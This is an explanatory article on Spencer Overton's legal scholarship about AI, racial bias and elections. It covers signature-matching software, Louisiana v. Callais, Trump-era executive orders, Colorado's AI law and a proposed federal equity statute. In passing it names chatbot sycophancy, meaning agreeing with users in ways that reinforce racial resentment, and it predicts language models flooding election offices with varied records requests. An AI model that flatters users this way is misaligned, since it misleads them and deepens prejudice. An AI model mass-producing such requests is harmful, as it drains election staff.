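Some counties use software for the first check. It compares the signature on the ballot with one on file, measuring features such as height, width, symmetry and stroke direction, and produces a score. In many counties, a ballot that scores above a threshold goes straight to counting, and a person examines only those below it. Overton gave two reasons why the scores may be less reliable for some groups. Developers generally train the software on English handwriting, which may differ from that of people who usually write in another language. Vendors may also train it on signatures from a less diverse population than the county's.

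Suppose two groups each cast 10,000 ballots with genuine signatures, and the software wrongly flags 4% of the first group's ballots and 8% of the second's. Staff then review 400 ballots from the first group and 800 from the second. If they wrongly reject a quarter of the flagged ballots from each group, the first group loses 100 ballots and the second loses 200, so the software's bias still affects the result even though staff treated both groups alike. If staff instead wrongly reject half of the second group's flagged ballots, that group loses 400, four times as many as the first. Many states let voters correct a signature problem, so the final loss also depends on who receives the notice and responds in time.

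A state audit in Washington found a gap of this size in 2020, when officials rejected Black voters' ballots over signatures four times as often as white voters'. But only one county there used automated verification, so most of the disparity must have come from human judgment. Overton acknowledged that software may be less biased than people, but said that "bias is bias." That is a good reason to audit the software, but it does not show that counties should go back to checking signatures by hand. He also reported accuracy rates from 74% to 96%, partly from a 2015 survey of handwriting research, which is weak evidence of how well the products counties use now work.

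The evidence on voter rolls is more direct. Gregory Huber and colleagues studied Wisconsin's list of voters who had supposedly moved, and found that it was wrong about 2.7% of the white voters on it and 6.5% of the voters of color. In another test, name-matching algorithms made more errors on common Asian American names, partly because many are short and share vowels. The algorithms did better than average on common Black names, so they are not biased against every minority group.

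Overton also feared deliberate attacks on election offices in the roughly 400 counties where people of color are the majority. Election deniers have flooded officials with public-records requests since 2020, often copying the same text. A language model could write thousands of different requests that seem to come from different people, leaving staff less time to prepare for Election Day. This use of AI is still a prediction, but officials in these counties were already twice as likely to have received threats as those in majority-white counties.

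### Why existing law falls short, and what *Callais* changed

The Voting Rights Act bans voter intimidation, and in 2023 a federal court applied that ban to the 2020 robocalls that warned Black voters about police and debt collectors. But Overton doubted that the ban would cover a message that only gives the wrong election day, because it contains no threat. The Constitution's Equal Protection Clause is little help against biased software because it requires proof of discriminatory intent.

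That left Section 2 of the Act, which prohibits voting practices that result in unequal opportunity. The Supreme Court had already narrowed it in *Brnovich v. Democratic National Committee* (2021), telling judges to consider how far a rule departs from standard practice in 1982 and to disregard mere inconvenience. Overton imagined an official whose AI tool predicts that moving extended early voting from Thursday to Wednesday will lower turnout among opponents, most of them people of color. He thought the change would probably be legal if there were no evidence of racial intent.

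The Supreme Court made the law much harder to use in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). Louisiana had made a second of its six congressional districts majority-Black after a federal judge held that Section 2 probably required it. The justices voted six to three to strike down the new map as an unconstitutional racial gerrymander. They held that Section 2 applies only when evidence supports "a strong inference" of intentional discrimination.

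People challenging a map must now offer an alternative drawn without using race that meets all of the state's lawful goals, including partisan ones. They must also show that party preference does not explain racial bloc voting. These conditions are very hard to meet where most Black voters are Democrats. Justice Elena Kagan wrote in dissent that proving a racial motive would be "nearly impossible," and Stanford Law School's *Bang, Bang, Bang* described the new Section 2 as merely restating the constitutional ban on purposeful vote dilution. Some legislatures had already eliminated majority-minority districts by mid-May, the Congressional Research Service reported in *Congressional Redistricting* (2026).

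The majority justified the change partly by progress in turnout, noting that Black voters had turned out at higher rates than white voters in two of the previous five presidential elections. Obama won both of those elections, and Black turnout has been lower than white turnout in all three presidential elections since.

*How AI will be used against Louisiana's Black voters* (2026), an opinion article in Amsterdam News, argued that the *Callais* ruling shields AI-generated maps from judicial review. This overstates the ruling's effect, because a challenge can still succeed if a state has no legitimate reason for rejecting every map with a majority-minority district. Overton had left redistricting out of the Iowa article. He wrote that gerrymandering is relatively simple math and that Supreme Court justices were a greater threat to fair maps than new technology, a view the ruling supports.

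The new test concerns district maps, but part of the reasoning is broader. The Supreme Court said that a law prohibiting "mere disparate impact" does not properly enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which bans only intentional discrimination. A county could use the same argument to defend signature software that unintentionally rejects Asian American voters' ballots at a higher rate. Courts could still treat ballot rules differently, but disparate impact, the legal theory that best fits unintentional bias, is now in doubt.

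### The four principles

Overton did not think that a single law could address all these harms, so he proposed principles for lawmakers and companies to adapt.

| Principle | Main policies |
|---|---|
| Anticipate racial harms to democracy | A duty of care for developers; testing before release and independent monitoring afterward; security help for local election offices |
| Support pluralism and prevent algorithmic discrimination | Racial impact assessments; representative data; independent audits and public disclosure of disparities; human review of flagged ballots and registrations |
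| Limit racial disinformation and manipulation | A ban on using generative AI to deceive people about when, where and how to vote; watermarks and provenance records; disclosure of ad targeting; stronger data privacy |
| Provide accountability | Whistleblower protection; enforcement by governments and private lawsuits; no immunity for AI companies over what their tools generate; limits on automated voter purges and challenges |

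The duty of care is the broadest idea and the hardest to apply. Overton wanted developers not to build any system that they could reasonably foresee might contribute to racial harm. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any general-purpose model, because a model that can translate a ballot into Spanish can also write disinformation in Spanish. The audits and human reviews are easier to apply because they cover a particular system whose error rates officials can measure.

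As an accountability measure, he also suggested that Congress require federal approval of all AI-created maps and voting rules for federal elections. He argued that a nationwide requirement would avoid the defect that had doomed preclearance, its coverage of only selected places. After *Callais*, Congress might have to rely on its separate constitutional power over congressional elections to block rules solely because of their unequal effects.

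### Free speech and equal treatment

Overton expected opposition on First Amendment grounds. The Supreme Court has protected some deliberate lies, and many courts treat computer code as speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson have argued that the Constitution protects AI output because of the rights of the people who create and use the programs. Overton replied that legislators routinely write laws with constitutional limits in mind, and that private companies can adopt rules that government could not impose. He objected to treating "free speech" and "colorblindness" as "magic words" that end debate.

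This reply works for lies about voting procedures, which the Supreme Court has indicated states may ban. It works less well for his wish to protect democracy from AI that promotes "polarization" and "cultural anxiety." People disagree about which political messages do that, and a government that decided would be judging viewpoints. Overton saw this difficulty and asked, without answering, whether his principles would prohibit subtle messages that reduce anti-Black bias, covert messages that raise Latino turnout, or historical accounts of racism that make some readers hostile.

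*Callais* strengthens the equal-protection objection. The majority wrote that "allowing race to play any part in government decisionmaking" departs from the rule in almost every other context. An election office would almost certainly lose in court if it set a lower signature threshold for Asian American voters. It would have a much stronger defense if it measured errors by race and then bought better software for everyone, because it would be treating each voter alike. Overton's audits are therefore safer than any remedy that sorts voters by race.

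Bloomberg Government's *Voting Rights Case Sets Stage for 2050's Multiracial Democracy* (2026) says that race-conscious parts of the Voting Rights Act may raise different considerations as the population changes. Overton starts from the same forecast, that the country will have no ethnic majority by 2050, and concludes that protection is becoming more urgent.

He also answered critics who want to abolish AI in elections and who fear that principles like his give companies undeserved legitimacy. He thought politicians and companies would keep using AI for competitive advantage whatever abolitionists said, so guidance for those willing to use it well would achieve more. He said he might change his mind if they consistently failed to act.

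### What AI could do for voters of color

Overton first presented the other half of his argument in a 2025 keynote, *Analyzing the Benefits of Artificial Intelligence to Racially Inclusive Democracy*, and the Utah Law Review published the article of the same name in 2026. He argued that writers who expect AI to make democracy more participatory and less biased overlook political, racial and economic barriers, and that some of their technical and legal proposals could widen racial gaps in political power.

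The Iowa article helps explain how a well-meant proposal could do this. If a legislature used AI to summarize public opinion, groups that appear less often in the data would seem smaller or less concerned than they are. Unequal access is another risk, since a persuasion tool that only wealthy campaigns can afford adds to their advantage.

Even so, he thinks some tools could narrow gaps in turnout and make government more responsive to communities of color. Translation is the clearest case. AI can rewrite ballot measures in plain language and translate them into languages that election offices rarely offer, and voice tools can help people who read little or whose language has no written form. People still need to check the translations, because AI systems have been better at translating into English than out of it. Small community groups and candidates with little money could also use AI for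 voter outreach that once required a large staff.

To make such uses more likely, Overton favors strong accountability laws and public AI infrastructure that marginalized communities can use. He does not think either can replace an updated Voting Rights Act. A week after *Callais*, he published *How to secure a multiracial democracy despite the Supreme Court* (2026), an opinion article in The Hill about proportional representation. Under that system, parties win seats in proportion to their votes, so a minority group can elect candidates without a legislature drawing a district around it.

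## The critique of Trump administration AI policy and the proposed statute

In *Ethnonationalism by Algorithm* (2026), a Howard Law Journal article, Overton turned from AI's effects on voters to federal AI policy. He argued that the second Trump administration had removed protections against algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system unjustifiably treats a protected group worse or produces worse results for it. He saw this as part of a wider effort to define the nation by race and culture, and he outlined a statute to reverse it.

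Federal agencies reported more than 2,100 uses of AI in 2024 and classified 351 of them as affecting people's rights or safety. Customs officers use AI to assess the risk travelers pose, and the IRS uses it to help choose whom to audit. In August 2025, the General Services Administration arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT for $1.

### Digital ethnonationalism

Ethnonationalism is an ideology that defines who belongs to a nation by shared ancestry, culture and language. Overton's American examples include the original Constitution's support for slavery, state laws that let only white men vote, and the Naturalization Act of 1790, which limited naturalization to free white people. "Digital ethnonationalism" is his term for digital tools that advance a racially exclusive idea of the nation, whether through deliberate use or through careless design or deployment. He and the law professor Danielle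 Citron develop the idea in "Digital Nationalism," an article for the University of Pennsylvania Law Review about technology policy and platforms.

He identified four channels of harm: bias, homogenization, deception and manipulation. His discussion of the last two largely repeats his earlier work on impersonation and persuasive chatbots, but he added "sycophancy," the tendency of chatbots to agree with users, which can reinforce racial resentment. He also showed that more data about a group does not always reduce bias. The engineer Deborah Raji found that colleagues had trained a pornography filter on adult sites, where darker-skinned people were common, and on "safe" stock photos of mostly lighter-skinned people. The filter learned to associate dark skin with pornography.

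He cited more evidence for homogenization than he had in the Iowa article. One study found that 21 leading language models converged on similar answers and failed to reflect the range of human preferences. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that decisions can get worse overall when many organizations adopt the same algorithm, even if it is the most accurate choice for each of them. When employers use different methods, one may hire a good applicant whom another overlooked, but employers that share an algorithm all overlook the same applicant. This result applies to anyone the algorithm misjudges, so it harms racial minorities more than others only if the algorithm misjudges them more often.

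### The four executive orders

On January 20, 2025, President Trump used Executive Order 14,148 to rescind 78 orders and memoranda, including President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Biden had told agencies to use their civil rights offices to prevent discrimination by AI, and had directed several departments to write guidance on hiring, housing, health care and schools. Overton called this the most comprehensive federal effort of its kind, though he acknowledged that it did not bind independent agencies and that any later president could undo it. The repeal left the civil rights statutes in force.

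Order 14,179 (January 23, 2025) made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and directed agencies to remove rules that hindered that goal. It called for AI free of "ideological bias" and did not mention algorithmic discrimination. Overton read it as rejecting the idea that government should protect the public from AI's harms.

Executive Order 14,319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" (July 23, 2025), set two conditions for the language models that agencies buy. A model must be "truth-seeking," which means it must prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. It must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into its answers. Overton argued that these conditions treat bias reduction as a form of bias.

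Executive Order 14,365 (December 11, 2025) targeted state AI laws. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money and other grants from states. Overton said the order would likely leave a vacuum, because the federal government had given up its own safeguards and was now penalizing states for adopting their own. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that summer against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation.

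### What the budget office removed and kept

In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget implemented the orders by replacing two Biden-era memos, one on using AI and one on buying it, with M-25-21 and M-25-22.

| Subject | 2024 memos | 2025 memos |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use, impact assessments, human oversight | Required for systems that affect rights | Kept for "high-impact" systems |
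| Discrimination | Look for proxies for race, compare results across groups, reduce disparities | General aim of protecting civil rights and mitigating unlawful discrimination |
| Consultation | Affected communities, including underserved ones | Public input in general |
| Opting out | Human review instead of AI, where practicable | Removed |
| Notice of adverse decisions | Consider several languages | Removed |
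| Vendors | Identify biases, report performance by demographic group, share results of bias tests | Removed, though agencies must still monitor civil rights risks |

Agencies can still test for racial disparities, but an agency that doesn't want to find them can skip the comparison. The remaining tests may miss these disparities. For example, a system that is 97% accurate for four-fifths of the population and 87% accurate for everyone else is 95% accurate overall.

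A third memo, M-26-04, put Order 14,319 into effect in December 2025. Agencies must write the two conditions into every new contract for a language model and, where practicable, add them to existing contracts before renewal.

Other agencies withdrew guidance. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rescinded 67 documents, including a reminder that lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit even when a complex algorithm made the decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops federal technical standards, removed "AI fairness" from its agreements with research partners. Overton acknowledged that the rollback was not total and that some older material remains in government archives.

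### The retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 Trump told agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then stopped investigating disparate impact claims, and in December the Justice Department repealed its rules against unjustified unequal effects in federally funded programs. Overton considers this especially damaging in cases involving AI, because an algorithm has no motive that a plaintiff could prove, and it can infer race from geography or education even if its designers leave race out.

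The administration argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to consider race and to balance their workforces by race. Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer whom Overton cites, replies that the doctrine applies only to significant disparities, lets defendants justify the challenged practice, and does not require equal results. The effect of the retreat varies by field. Workers can still bring their own disparate-impact suits because Congress wrote the theory into employment law in 1991. The Supreme Court ruled out such private suits under the funding statute in 2001, so the Justice Department's rules mattered more there.

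### The case for the orders

The administration's main example of "woke AI" was Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced images of a Black George Washington and racially diverse Nazis. Google explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people without distinguishing general requests from historical ones. Smith (2026), who criticized the administration's policy in *The Trump Administration's AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, agreed with David Sacks, Trump's former AI policy lead, that this tuning was a bad intervention, but argued that one failure does not discredit the successful interventions.

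The administration's case against state AI laws centered on Colorado's 2024 law, which required developers and users of important AI systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The administration warned in Order 14,365 that the law might force models to "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects. Overton replied that the law did not require false results or equal outcomes.

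Supporters argue more broadly in the America First Policy Institute's *America First AI Agenda* that heavy regulation would hand leadership in AI to China, that chatbots are deeply biased against conservatives, and that Order 14,319 was a good first step toward exposing the values companies build into them. They also reject acceleration "without any guardrails" and want companies to publish the subjective judgments embedded in their models. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's models lean liberal, which gives some support to the complaint about political bias. But that complaint does not answer Overton's evidence of racial bias, because a model can lean left on policy and still rate a job applicant lower for having a name common among Black Americans.

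### Does Order 14,319 ban bias reduction?

Overton's description of the order's effect varies. In his introduction, he wrote that it "affirmatively barred agencies" from buying AI tuned to reduce racial bias. Later he wrote that such tuning "could disqualify" a developer, and in a footnote he wrote that the order is probably too vague to enforce and works by intimidation.

The weaker version fits the order's text better. The order covers only language models, so it does not apply to facial recognition, medical risk scores or most audit selection, which provide much of the best evidence of racial bias. It permits ideological judgments that users ask for or can easily see, and it directed the budget office to let vendors comply by disclosing documents such as a model's instructions and evaluations. It also lists racial discrimination among the faults it aims to prevent. A developer who retrains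 a model to rate identical résumés equally, whatever the applicant's name, should therefore not violate the order.

But the same list of suspect concepts includes "unconscious bias," "systemic racism" and the manipulation of racial representation in a model's output. A developer who adjusts a model so that its stories about doctors feature people of several races might well violate the order. A cautious vendor could abandon both kinds of adjustment. Overton fears this chilling effect, although he names no developer that lost a contract over such adjustments.

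Officials could exploit the vagueness. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025) cites Missouri's attorney general, who demanded explanations from four AI companies because their chatbots had ranked Trump last among recent presidents on antisemitism. Overton also asks whether a model that rejects false claims of election fraud would count as truthful or partisan.

### A "coordinated legal strategy"

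Overton describes the policies as "a coordinated legal strategy to encode ethnonationalist priorities" into future infrastructure. This is a claim about purpose, but his definition of digital ethnonationalism includes accidental harm, so showing that the policies fit the definition cannot establish their purpose. A biased system that Biden's officials bought by mistake would also fit the definition.

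He therefore needs separate evidence of intent. The orders and memos refer to one another and together remove one kind of safeguard at each level of government, which is good evidence of a coordinated effort against race-conscious policy. To connect this effort with ethnic dominance, he relies on the administration's record outside AI. The administration suspended refugee admissions, made an exception for white South Africans, and then set the lowest annual limit on record (7,500) while giving them priority. It also made English the official language and restored the former names of military bases that had honored Confederates.

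The refugee policy is the strongest of these examples because it favored a specific white population. But the AI documents also fit a simpler explanation, that officials wanted less regulation and believed government should ignore race. Overton accepts that economic motives "likely play a role" and replies that the effect on people harmed by the systems is the same whatever the motive. That is a sound reason to oppose the policies, but it doesn't show what officials intended.

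### Colorado's retreat

Order 14,365 soon had a test case. On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block Colorado's law, arguing among other things that the law would compel developers to make their models express the state's preferred views. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, according to the National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026). This was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law. On April 27 a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request, HR Dive (2026) reported.

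Colorado then replaced the law before it took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the new version on May 14, and it applies from January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it. People will receive notice when automated tools materially influence important decisions about them, and after an adverse decision they can correct errors and ask for human review (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The legislature dropped the duty to prevent discrimination and the requirement for impact assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce the new law (EPIC, *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*). The Colorado magazine Yellow Scene objected that a company need not audit the system behind a decision, so the burden falls on the person affected.

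These events partly confirm Overton's view that Washington would use pressure to achieve what Congress had refused to enact. But Polis, a Democrat, had asked for revisions when he signed the original law in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it in 2025. According to LexBlog, business pressure and the governor's working group were the main causes of the rewrite, and federal pressure contributed.

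In a national framework released in March 2026, the administration also asked Congress to override state AI laws. Smith criticized the framework for omitting algorithmic discrimination.

### The Equitable AI in Government Act

Overton's proposed statute would bind federal agencies and the contractors acting for them. He describes its provisions but does not draft a full bill. The statute is based on four values, each matched to one of the harms he identifies.

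| Harm | Value | Main duties for every covered system |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Fairness | No facial recognition in the United States unless tests show that it does not discriminate in treatment or effect |
| Homogenization | Pluralism | Regular audits of performance across groups; translation and transcription tools for different languages and dialects |
| Deception | Authenticity | A verifiable seal on official communications; visible labels and embedded data on AI-generated content |
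| Manipulation | Autonomy | No psychological profiling or microtargeting without independent review, disclosure and consent; no AI to suppress protest |

Some of these duties need limits that he does not supply. Almost any facial recognition system will show some difference between groups, and he does not say how much is acceptable. He would also ban intentional government deception in any medium. Taken literally, that ban would end undercover police work.

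High-risk uses would face more scrutiny. An agency would have to decide whether a system could plausibly cause material harm in fields such as employment, policing, immigration or government benefits. If not, it would record its reasons and send them to the Justice Department and the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. If so, an independent auditor would examine the system before anyone used it and compare it with non-automated alternatives. The agency would have to act on the auditor's recommendations, test the system in real conditions, and commission a new audit every year.

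Each agency would appoint a chief AI equity officer, and a new office in the Justice Department would monitor compliance. The budget office could approve waivers of up to a year. The proposal would give much of the enforcement to the institutions Overton accuses of dismantling the current protections. About three-quarters of the lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division left in 2025. As a safeguard, he would let private citizens and state attorneys general sue.

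### How the Act would apply to tax audits

Overton cites research showing that Black taxpayers who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, were three to five times as likely to be audited as other claimants. If an AI system chose 3% of 250,000 Black claimants and 1% of 750,000 other claimants for audits, it would select 7,500 people from each group.

Overton's list of high-risk fields does not include tax enforcement, but it does include "government benefits (including fraud prevention)," which probably covers this credit. The tax service would therefore need an independent audit before using the system. Tax returns do not ask for race, so the auditor would have to estimate it, for example from names and addresses. The auditor would find the threefold gap and ask whether a legitimate goal justified it.

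The answer could depend on what the system is built to find. Hadi Elzayn and colleagues simulated different ways of selecting these audits and found that looking for wrongly claimed credits tended to lead to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, while looking for the most underreported tax would not. An auditor could recommend changing what the system looks for, and the same rule would then apply to every taxpayer.

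The right to human review would help less. A reviewer might find good grounds for each of the 7,500 audits of Black claimants and never notice that the system had passed over similar returns from other people. The annual audits would help more because the disparity is visible only in the totals. Overton's definition of AI excludes conventional software that follows rules written by people, so the tax service could produce the same disparity with such a program and fall outside the Act.

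### His replies to objections

Overton anticipated the complaint that the Act ignores private companies, which build most AI. The federal government requested $3.3 billion for AI research and development in 2025, while private investment in American AI reached $109.1 billion in 2024. He replied that government has a special duty to serve everyone and that its purchasing standards can influence the market. He acknowledged that the administration's preference for ready-made commercial products weakens that influence.

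Overton answered those who think Congress will never pass the Act by saying that states and cities can adopt parts of it, citing Colorado as an example. Colorado repealed its law six weeks after the article appeared. A state could still apply his rules to its own agencies, which would give companies less reason to sue than a law governing the whole private sector.

On innovation, Overton argued that people and foreign governments will adopt American AI more readily if they trust it, and that the European Union already ties market access to protections for rights. This is plausible, but he did not estimate the Act's costs or how much it would increase adoption.

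Overton's constitutional defense is strongest on government contracts. The Supreme Court lets the government choose what it pays for, so the government can require bias audits of the AI it buys. But Trump can use the same principle to defend Executive Order 14,319, which also sets terms for government purchases. Overton's better objection to that order is that it is vague.

On equal protection, he argued that measuring racial disparities does not allocate anything by race, and he cited a 2023 appeals court decision upholding a race-neutral school admissions policy that increased minority enrollment. He wrote before *Callais*, in which the Supreme Court took a stricter view of the use of race in government decisions. That ruling's limits on Congress's power over state elections would not apply to rules for federal agencies, but changing a system because of its racial effects would still invite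 a challenge.

He also rejected the argument that the Act would provoke a backlash, writing that lawmakers have historically deepened exclusion when they delayed for fear of backlash.

### Related bills and his project's work

Several bills from 2024 resemble parts of his proposal, but none became law in that Congress. The closest was Senator Edward Markey's AI Civil Rights Act, which more than 80 civil rights groups endorsed. It has a similar two-step review and covers private companies, but it is unclear whether it would bind federal agencies. It also does not directly address language access, deepfakes or manipulation.

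In January 2026, Overton's Multiracial Democracy Project launched a technology program led by Dhanaraj Thakur, a researcher on technology and human rights (GW Law, 2026). Overton also organized a two-day meeting at Stanford, together with the law professors Guy-Uriel Charles and Ralph Richard Banks, for AI researchers, company representatives and civil rights lawyers. The technology program, now called the Fair Technology Initiative, trains civil rights organizations to influence AI policy. According to the Multiracial Democracy Project, its researchers are also studying whether companies are more likely to put data centers in neighborhoods with more people of color, and who bears the costs.
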